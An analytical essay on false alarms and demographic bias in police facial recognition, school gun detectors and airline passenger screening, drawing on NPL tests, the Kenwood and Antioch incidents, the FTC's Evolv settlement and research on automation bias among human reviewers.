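*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made demographic differences in face software widely known. It found that commercial products performed best for men and white people and poorly for women and Black people. Those products guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's, so their errors were wrong gender labels rather than false matches. In 2019, NIST tested face matching and found that many one-to-one algorithms had false positive rates 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, though the size of the gap depended heavily on the algorithm.

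Corsight gave Essex Police more recent NIST figures, from 2022. At a threshold where white men had a false match rate of 0.001, the rate was 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. Jennings subtracts the lowest rate from the highest to get a "bias differential" of 0.0006, which he calls the lowest of any algorithm at the time. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the company's figures.

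Even if the figures are correct, they come from conditions very different from those on a street. NPL's results at the Essex threshold imply roughly one false match per 100 million comparisons, so the NIST threshold allowed false matches about 100,000 times as often. Subtraction is also a poor way to compare small rates, because the difference is always small, even though the highest rate here was 2.2 times the lowest.

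NPL tested the Essex software with a watchlist of 180,000, long enough to produce some false alerts.

| Threshold | Listed people detected | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, Asian | False positive rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 6.98% | 3.27% | 0.30% |
| 45 | 94% | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 55 | 89% | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 60 | 87% | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |
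| 63 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Black women had the highest rate, 10.24% at a threshold of 40, against 0.24% for white women. The watchlist had about 60,000 pictures from each of the three ethnic groups, so its make-up doesn't explain the difference. In ordinary use, a watchlist's make-up can also cause differences. False matches are usually between people of the same sex and ethnicity, so a group with more pictures on the list has more chances of a false match. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that the force does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists.

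### What the threshold does to the gap

Most comparisons between strangers give low scores, and a few give high ones. If the scores for one group run somewhat higher, more of that group's comparisons exceed any given threshold. Raising the threshold pushes every group's false positive rate towards zero, so the gap in percentage points must shrink too. The gap widens again when the police lower the threshold. In NPL's test, the gap between Black and white participants was 6.7 percentage points at a threshold of 40 and about 0.5 at 55.

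Raising the threshold need not shrink the ratio between two groups' false positive rates. NPL found that each increase of 3.5 in the threshold roughly halved the overall rate. If both groups' rates halve in this way, the ratio between them stays the same at every threshold. The rate for Black participants was 23 times the rate for white participants at a threshold of 40 and 29 times at 45. At higher thresholds, white participants had no false alerts, so the ratio cannot be calculated. Black participants had a higher rate at 50 than white participants had at 40.

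At a threshold of 55, the software produced only seven false alerts, which came from three people. NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups and concluded that the software was "equitable" at this threshold, but it acknowledges that there were too few false alerts to reveal a difference. The result therefore doesn't show that the groups have equal rates, though it does suggest that the harm is small. With a watchlist of 2,000, about the Essex average, the false alert rate for Black participants at 55 would be around 1 in 17,000.

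NPL's 2023 tests of NEC's software, which the Metropolitan Police use, showed a similar pattern. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 (the Met's current setting) or higher, and eight at 0.60 to 0.62, with no significant imbalance between groups. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more false positives, and they affected significantly more Black people. Essex Police promised in an earlier assessment to use "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but that figure came from the NEC tests, and Essex uses Corsight's software, which scores matches on a different scale.

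The largest gap is in searches of the Police National Database. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives false positive rates from NPL's tests of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the testers used a lower setting. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

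An investigator looking for a burglar notices when a stricter threshold shortens the list of possible matches, but the people it leaves off never know. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, was not told either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm without statistically significant bias and planned to test it in early 2026.

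### Why Essex Police paused

Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition on 26 August 2025, but the pause became widely known only in March 2026, when the regulator published an audit. The force has given two reasons for the pause. Jennings writes that deployments stopped after the three false alerts that month, and he also lists the pause among the responses to the Cambridge study. When the force later explained the pause, it mentioned only the study.

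The Cambridge researchers measured how often the software detected actors on the watchlist, how often it raised an alert for actors who were not on it, and whether either rate varied with age, sex or ethnicity. It detected men more often than women, and Black participants more often than white ones, the latter by about 10 in every 100. This is almost the reverse of the complaint in *Gender Shades*, because the software worked better for Black people, which made the police more likely to find them. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, quote one of the researchers, the criminologist Matt Bland, who thought the difference warranted further investigation.

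A police force could reply that it has a lawful reason to look for everyone it correctly identifies. That is a fair defence of each stop, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a white person the police want just as much is more likely to walk past unidentified.

False alerts were rare in the Cambridge study, but four of the six people affected were Black, in a sample that was about a quarter Black. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If each false alert independently had a one in four chance of involving a Black participant, four or more out of six would do so about 4% of the time. Six people are too few to establish whether false alerts disproportionately affect Black people, but the force goes too far in saying that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

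The Cambridge team suggested a lower threshold, which would narrow the gap in detection. In NPL's data, lowering it from 55 to 40 cuts the gap between Black and white men from about eight points to about four and a half, but it also brings back the gap in false positives. No single threshold keeps both gaps small, so a police force has to decide which inequality matters more. NPL treats false positives as the more serious problem, since they can lead an officer to stop someone.

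Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against setting the threshold below 50 without exceptional need. He also advised against going above 55, because the software would miss more offenders. Essex Police kept 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. An authorising officer may lower the threshold for a particular operation if they write down the reasons.

### How many clean trials are enough

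Before its first deployments, Essex Police tested the software on its own officers and recorded no false positives at a threshold of 45. The force concluded that this setting was safe, but then chose 55. A result of no false positives is stronger evidence when the test is larger.

Suppose a system has a true failure rate of p and goes through n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

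(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

At this level of confidence, a clean run of 300 trials therefore rules out only failure rates above 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials.

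NPL's test had 401 participants, who made 3,988 walks past the cameras. There were no false alerts at a threshold of 63, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,300 for the 180,000-person watchlist, or 1 in 13,000 for a list a tenth as long. NPL estimates a rate below 1 in 20,000 for the shorter list. That may well be right, but the absence of false alerts at 63 isn't enough on its own to establish it.

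The walks were not independent either. Most participants walked past about ten times, and someone who resembles a person on the list is likely to set off more than one alert, as happened at 55. If each participant counts as one trial, the bound for the long watchlist is 3/401, or about 0.75% of people. The evidence is equivalent to somewhere between 401 and 3,988 independent trials. There is much less evidence for a single group, since only 60 participants were Black women.

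Small tests can also make a system look worse than it is. For a watchlist of 1,800, NPL estimated one false alert per 57,000 faces at the Essex threshold. The cameras scanned about 2.6 million faces in the first 76 deployments, so the force might have expected around 45 false alerts, but it recorded four. Much of the difference could be because NPL based its figure on three people, or because the mix of people in Essex was different.

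Since April, the software has scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If that is accurate, the false-match rate is below about 1 in 118,000. This bound applies only to that version of the software and to the streets, weather and watchlists in those deployments. Corsight says it has changed the algorithm to reduce the difference in detection between groups. After such a change, the count of scans without a false match should restart from zero, unless there is good reason to think the change could not have made anything worse.

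### Compared with people

Supporters of the technology reply that the alternative, human eyesight, is worse. Policing Insight argues that human observers make far more mistakes at similar tasks, citing NIST's evaluations of the algorithms. This is very plausible for clear, front-facing photographs of strangers. Most people find it hard to tell whether two such pictures show the same person, and the best algorithms rarely get it wrong. Even Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, which is critical of the police, concedes that objections based on inaccuracy will become less convincing as accuracy improves.

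The evidence is weaker for dark or angled pictures. The software performs much worse on them than it does at its best, and it may or may not still outperform people. A fair comparison would test both on the same bad pictures.

A fair comparison with human officers would have to count mistakes as well as error rates. Essex Police compare their cameras to an officer on a busy high street with a dossier of 1,000 photographs. The software would surely do better than that officer, but forces seldom give officers this task, so a false alert from a camera is often an extra mistake rather than a replacement for a human one. Two officers will also usually confuse different people, whereas the same software with the same watchlist photograph may flag the same innocent passer-by at every camera van she walks past.

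## Automated weapon detection and border screening

Face recognition works from a photograph of a particular person, whereas gun detectors and passenger-screening programs work only from a general description of a threat. Real threats are very rare among the people screened, so most alerts will be false unless the software almost never errs. The harm a false alert does depends on the response, which may be a guard opening a bag, an official asking questions, or police arriving with guns drawn.

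### From a camera frame to a call to the police

The program that searches school footage for guns is usually an object detector, which scores many regions of the picture separately and draws a box around any region whose score for "gun" is above the threshold. In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Musa quotes Dave Fraser, chief executive of the American vendor Omnilert, as saying that its software detects a gun less than a second after it becomes visible. The software then sends a picture, a short video and the camera's location to someone who checks whether the threat is real. Fraser says an emergency response usually begins in under 20 seconds, though both times are the company's own figures.

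Distance makes detection harder. If a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 20 metres of a cafeteria, a 20-centimetre handgun spans about 19 pixels, which leaves little detail to distinguish it from a phone. If the image covers only 5 metres, the same gun spans about 77 pixels. A coat or backpack can hide a gun at any distance.

The software also has to check a very large number of images. The school district in Baltimore County, Maryland, runs Omnilert on about 9,500 cameras, according to the state's inspector general for education. At one frame per second from each camera, the software would check about 820 million frames a day, so even one false alert per 100 million frames would mean about eight false alerts a day. The Baltimore Banner reports that the district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. The system's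 precision may differ from this figure, because an alert about a police officer's gun is correct but needs no call. Still, the staff who check these alerts presumably cancel almost all of them.

### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. He had just eaten a bag of crisps and put the empty bag in his pocket. Several police officers drove up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found the bag (The Baltimore Banner).

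Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the alert. Together with Omnilert's statements, the inspector general's findings and police video, it shows fairly well what each group knew.

| Time | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring team | Judged that the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the district |
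| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a school-safety facilitator with the county police | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| Before 7:17 | Kenwood's principal | Opened the alert, enlarged the image and missed the cancellation |
| 7:17 | The principal, then the school's police officer | The principal reported the alert, and the officer called the local precinct because it was after hours |
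| 7:23 | The first police officer to arrive | Was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |
| At the scene | Several officers | Looked at the picture and concluded that it looked more like a bag |

Two groups reviewed the image before the police came, and they disagreed. In describing its procedure, the district leaves out the vendor's review and says alerts go straight to its own safety staff. Those staff assessed the image correctly within two minutes. The principal called the school's officer eleven minutes after that.

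The police department's facilitator had helped to cancel the alert, and ten of the fifteen people who received the notification worked for the department. But the officers who drove to the school had a report of a weapon. They gathered around the picture and began to doubt it only at the scene, as WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes.

Under the district's rules, the software could trigger a police response only if safety staff validated the alert. This is the second degree of delegation. The principal also got a copy "for awareness purposes". But a principal who believes there is a gunman outside the school is likely to call somebody, and neither the school's officer nor the precinct needed a validated alert to act, so the copy could lead to an armed response without any review. The district was unsure of its own procedure. A spokesperson first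 said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that principals are supposed to work with the central security office.

According to the inspector general, the principal missed the cancellation because the alert arrived as a text message with a link to the video, and someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook a second text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the grounds. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that principals had received the original training, because the district had no attendance logs.

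The reason for the software's alert is less clear. An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand, and said the system had not detected a bag of crisps as a threat. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of crisps.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and movement but not race. This reasoning is weak, because face recognition software can make more mistakes with some groups than with others without taking race into account. Settling the matter would require comparing false alert rates between groups. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, remains unconvinced by the finding. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which testing the software could not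 answer.

### A gun the cameras missed

The same company's software raised no alert before a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025. He killed Josselin Dayana Corea Escalante, who was 16, and then himself. Omnilert did raise alerts afterwards, when police officers arrived with their guns drawn.

The school district and the vendor, Omnilert, explain the miss differently. A district spokesman said the gunman wasn't close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. Omnilert says its product "did not malfunction in any way". It told WPLN News, a Nashville radio station, that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these, in the cafeteria, pointed at another part of the room. The software produced a false negative if the gun was in view but too small to recognise. If the gun was out of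 view, the software had nothing to detect, and the fault lay in where the district had installed it.

A vendor's detection rate may be accurate but still not reassure a parent, because the vendor can measure it using only guns that appear clearly in front of a camera. A school needs to know the rate for all the guns that people bring in. Suppose the software detects 95% of visible guns, but a gun is visible to a camera before the first shot in only one attack in five. The software would then give warning before the first shot in 19% of attacks. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, whom Musa interviewed, argues that attackers usually hide a gun until shortly before they use it. If he is right, better image recognition would make little difference.

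On 1 May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student the gunman wounded, sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. According to WTVF, a Nashville television station, he quotes marketing promises to detect firearms "before a shot is fired" in his complaint. He alleges that Omnilert later removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. No court has ruled on these allegations.

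No independent test of Omnilert's detection rate or false alert rate appears to be public. Schools have to judge the software from the vendor's assurances and individual incidents, which aren't enough to determine how often it misses a gun.

### Gates at the entrance

A sensor gate can find a gun inside a bag, while camera software can detect only a visible one. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes how the best-known product, Evolv Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency on which Ferguson sat, alleged that the gates detect only metal. This makes weapons harder to identify in a school, since a laptop contains more metal than a knife. But a guard who searches a bag after an alert can see immediately what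 set it off.

In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of deceiving its customers. Evolv had claimed its gates would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. The complaint alleged the gates missed weapons in several schools and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, for example, a gate failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. When officials then raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

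The complaint is not entirely clear about what this 50% measures. If half of all alerts were false, the other half would have been real weapons, which is hard to believe of a school. The figure makes more sense as the share of harmless people who set off an alert. At that rate, 1,000 students arriving in the morning would trigger about 500 searches. At 30 seconds each, these would take one guard more than four hours. The school could catch more knives only by giving up the speed and staff savings it had bought the gates for.

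The second part of the complaint concerned a test that Evolv had advertised as fully independent. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, ran the test at a stadium in Ohio in 2021. The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design it and worked with the center to remove negative results from the report. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes a 25-page public report and a 52-page version that the company withheld. According to the longer version, the gates detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and they detected only 58% of knives. IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, puts Evolv's false alarm rate at 5% to 60%. A range that wide is of little use to a school unless it knows which setting and which belongings produced each figure.

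The FTC's case against Evolv ended in a settlement, without a finding against the company. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the settlement, which a judge signed on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order forbids the company to make claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs without competent and reliable evidence. It also gave schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 a 60-day period to cancel them, unless they had run a pilot of at least 30 days or bought 15 or more gates. Evolv paid no financial penalty, and it says the FTC challenged its past marketing but not the core efficacy of its product.

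The order doesn't set a minimum detection rate. Evolv may keep selling a gate that misses many knives, as long as it doesn't claim otherwise. Nashville's schools began installing Evolv gates at Antioch within days of the shooting.

### Scoring air passengers

Border agencies screen records in much the same way. When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record with the itinerary, contact details, payment method, baggage and travelling companions. Authorities compare the record with lists of wanted people and stolen documents, and with criteria meant to flag people who are not yet on any list.

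Suppose an agency gives passengers two points for buying a ticket with cash, one for booking less than a day ahead, one for travelling without luggage and two for flying certain routes, and flags anyone with four points or more. A woman flying home to a funeral who pays cash at the airport the evening before and takes only a handbag scores four points and is flagged. Even if smugglers meet each criterion more often than other passengers, they are so rare that most flagged passengers could still be innocent.

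An agency will also struggle to learn how good its criteria are, because it discovers smuggled drugs mainly on the people it searches, and it searches mainly the people it has flagged. If it trains a new program on those results, the data will include few of the smugglers whom the old criteria missed. Searching some passengers at random would help, but it would also bother more innocent people.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this kind of screening in *Ligue des droits humains*, a June 2022 judgment on the EU's 2016 directive on passenger name records. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers had rejected the automated match for at least five out of six of the people identified. Even a match that survives review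 doesn't prove that the passenger has committed a crime.

Such a high rejection rate is some evidence that the reviewers were doing their job. The hypothetical border official, by contrast, approved 400 searches in a row. The Court relied heavily on human review as a safeguard. It required member states to set clear rules for how people review each match, and authorities to prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the machine's. The criteria must also take account of circumstances that point to innocence, such as the funeral.

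The directive requires authorities to set their criteria in advance, and the Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court was also concerned that people might not be able to understand why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make the match hard to review and hard to challenge in court.

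The scope of this limit is debatable. A model with frozen settings does not alter its own criteria, so a government could argue that the ruling allows it. But a frozen model can be as hard to understand as one that keeps learning. If the Court mainly wanted passengers and reviewers to be able to see the reasons for a match, freezing the model does not address that concern.

Since then, governments have been collecting more data on travellers. On 12 October 2025, the EU began introducing its Entry/Exit System, which records the faces and fingerprints of non-EU visitors on short stays and calculates whether they have overstayed. The EU's planned travel authorisation system for visa-exempt visitors, ETIAS, will compare applications with databases and risk indicators, and officials will examine any application that produces a match. In the United States, a rule that took effect in December 2025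 allows border officers to photograph all non-citizens when they enter and leave. That month, US Customs and Border Protection also proposed requiring visa-waiver travellers to disclose five years of social media accounts. The photographs mostly serve to verify identity, but social media posts would give officials and their software much more to interpret, and innocent people could easily look suspicious.

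### Whether false alarms are a price worth paying

The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, called the Kenwood incident unfortunate but reminded people that the system's purpose was to keep all students safe, according to ArcaMax, a news syndication site. Supporters of automated screening could defend such a remark as follows.

1. A weapon that gets past security can kill several people.
2. A false alarm costs a few minutes and a fright.
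3. The system finds some weapons in time to prevent deaths.
4. Preventing a few deaths outweighs causing many frights.
5. So the false alarms are a price worth paying.

The first premise is true, and the fourth is plausible as long as "many" doesn't mean millions. The second is roughly true of a bag search at a gate but false of an armed police response, in which a frightened teenager who reaches for his pocket might be shot. Nobody was shot at Kenwood, but Allen went into therapy and now avoids the benches where he was sitting.

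Little evidence supports the third premise. Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who co-directs a firearm injury institute at the University of Michigan, both told Musa that no data show gun detection software to be effective at preventing school shootings. In KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, a Utah school district reports a strong correlation between installing Evolv gates and a drop in weapons on campus. Deterrence, which a detection test would not measure, could explain the drop, but so could other causes. A Baltimore County councilman says that officials showed him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes.

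A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what evidence the argument needs. If a large district has 50 false police responses a year, and police kill someone in one of every 50,000 such responses, false alarms cause one death per thousand years. If the district can also expect one school shooting every hundred years, and the software saves a life in one of every ten, it saves one life per thousand years. The two effects then cancel out, before counting the handcuffed students or the cost of the contract. With different assumptions, either effect could easily be larger. An attack is far worse than a false alarm but also far rarer, so the difference in severity alone can't establish whether the software does more good than harm.

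The argument is also wrong to assume that every false alert must cause a false alarm for the police. In Charles County, also in Maryland, Omnilert's alerts go only to the security team, which reviews them before involving the police. The district's security director says it has had no false positives, though he also describes calling parents about children with toy guns, so he may not count those. The software could make the same mistakes there as in Baltimore County and still lead to fewer armed responses. The police response at Kenwood was therefore avoidable, even if some false alerts are not.

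Frequent false alerts can also make a detector less protective through alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding. If a detector catches 90% of visible guns but staff act promptly on only 60% of real alerts, only 54% of visible guns get a prompt response. Lowering the detection threshold to catch more guns could reduce that share if the additional false alerts make staff much less responsive.

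Police in Montgomery County, Maryland, deliberately leave some burglar alarms unanswered. The county's emergency centre received 17,310 calls related to burglar alarms in 2022. In 2023, police did not respond to 6,861 requests for officers. The county counts this as a benefit because false alarms take officers away from other events. A school could not sensibly adopt the same policy for reports of a gunman.

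Kenwood's principal made the opposite mistake by taking seriously an alert that district staff had already dismissed. Training could make principals more sceptical of alerts, but they may then also hesitate when the gun is real.

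## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Most policies on these systems rely on a person to stop the machine's mistakes. Safety staff in Baltimore County did catch one such mistake. The border official in the hypothetical case would have missed all of the machine's mistakes.

To catch errors, a reviewer needs information besides the machine's score, because otherwise she can do little but repeat it. She also needs time to look at the evidence, enough skill to judge it, and the authority to reject the machine's result without being heavily penalized. A guard who will lose his job for letting one gun through, but won't be criticized for needless searches, will search every bag the gate flags, however harmless it looks.

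### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, as when an officer stops a passer-by who plainly isn't the man in the watchlist photograph. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a guard ignores a visible gun because the detector didn't go off.

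Complacency is a failure to monitor, such as not looking at the picture. An operator with automation bias may look carefully and still see what the alert led him to expect. Anchoring is broader than automation bias because any earlier number or verdict, including a colleague's, can shift a person's judgement towards it.

Automation bias is hard to distinguish from reasonable trust because in both cases the person follows the machine's recommendation. If software is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 75%, she should usually follow it. Her trust becomes bias when it goes beyond what the software's record and the evidence in the case justify. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it better than one's own judgement. To show bias, researchers therefore need to know which advice was wrong and how people responded to it.

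### Reviewers who cannot tell faces apart

Some reviewers miss errors because the task is too hard for them. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. Without any software, the officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

The look-alikes on a candidate list can make the comparison harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people a passport application photograph and eight candidates that commercial software had picked from more than a million Australian passport pictures. Participants had 18 seconds to find an older photograph of the applicant or say there wasn't one. The candidates included one in half of the trials.

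The 24 passport officers, who did such checks as part of their daily work, were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the 48 untrained people and 69.1% for seven specialist examiners. Years of service made no measurable difference, and individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer, because someone who always answered "not there" would never catch a fraud but would have scored 50%, slightly more than the ordinary officers. In real passport work, where by one estimate about 1 application in 400 is fraudulent, the same answer would be right 99.75% of the time.

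The experiment didn't measure automation bias, because participants saw no scores or verdict. It also used software that is now old. But better software probably finds closer look-alikes, so the reviewer's task is unlikely to have become easier.

### How a verdict changes the reviewer's judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how knowing the machine's answer affects reviewers. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the responses of 343, who judged whether each of 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the other label for the rest, so half the labels were wrong.

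| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell the two kinds of pair apart from how much resemblance they demand before answering "same". Let h be the share of same-person pairs judged the same, f the share of different-person pairs judged the same, and z the function that turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

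d′ = z(h) − z(f)

criterion = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The labels had no clear effect on d′, but they moved the criterion. The volunteers apparently compared the faces about as well as before, but needed less resemblance to judge them a match when the label was "same person".

A human's label had the same effect as a computer's, although 18% of volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces and only 8% distrusted computers'. This looks more like anchoring than a special deference to machines. It also wasn't clearly irrational, since the volunteers didn't know that the labels were worthless. The effect may be larger when the faces are harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*).

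### A good tool and a weaker reviewer

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an experiment in which 129 people compared faces with help from a simulated system. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the researchers told participants so. Participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, judged whether they matched, saw the system's answer and then answered again.

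Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the system's answers, but the system alone would have scored 13 percentage points higher. Participants rejected some of its correct answers and adopted some of its wrong ones. On the six pairs of faces the system got wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy by 31% to 45% relative to the starting level, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

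People who had been guessing changed their answer to match the system on 30% of the trials it got right and 33% of those it got wrong. People who had answered "definitely" did so on 6.7% of trials, whether the system was right or wrong. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which person and system already agreed. Still, people seem to have followed the system when they doubted themselves, and there is little sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

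It might seem that these participants should simply have trusted the system more. Suppose a person who is right 65.3% of the time disagrees with a system that is right 92.3% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that the system is right is

(0.923 × 0.347) / (0.923 × 0.347 + 0.077 × 0.653) ≈ 86%

If the reviewer has no other information, she should adopt the system's answer every time. Her accuracy would rise to 92.3%, but she would never correct an error, so the agency would have no reason to pay for her review. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system is useful as a safeguard only if she has information the system lacks or can recognise the cases in which her own judgement is unusually good.

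Reviewers can miss even obvious errors. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) had a simulated facial recognition system make mistakes only on pairs of faces that more than 89% of people judge correctly. Participants still often failed to correct the mistakes.

Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched faces when these made up half of the pairs, and nearly half when they made up a tenth. About one in every 169 alerts from London's live facial recognition is confirmed false, so officers get little practice at rejecting them. Better software can still be worth having, because if it makes a tenth as many errors and reviewers miss twice the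 share of them, a fifth as many errors get through.

The evidence from police at work is thinner. In 2019, two academics, Fussey and Murray, reviewed the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition. According to Computer Weekly, they observed a "presumption to intervene": officers tended to approach the people the system flagged even when they didn't match the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* describes a press investigation which found that 15 of the 23 American police departments with detailed enough records had arrested people whom software picked out, despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Automation bias may explain part of this, but a busy detective might also stop looking for evidence after getting a name from an informant.

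### Soldiers, cadets and the USS Vincennes

Armed forces increasingly use software to recommend targets, as the US does with Maven. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries to test how people use such advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its recommendation was right.

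People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge come closer to the right level of trust.

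But switching includes changing to the correct answer, so it does not by itself show bias. Participants had also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, barely better than guessing, and following a well-tested adviser would be sensible for someone at that level.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. This time they checked whether the advice was right. On the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested.

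This is encouraging for military training, but it doesn't prove that training caused the difference, because West Point selects its students and the two surveys took place three years apart. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, and a 12-minute survey is very different from combat.

The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did, in 44.4% of all rounds against 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, but the figures appear to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so the cadets' 44.4% amounts to nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft without help, so they are very unlikely to have started with the wrong answer that often.

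People with the power to overrule a machine can reject a correct output, sometimes with disastrous results. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

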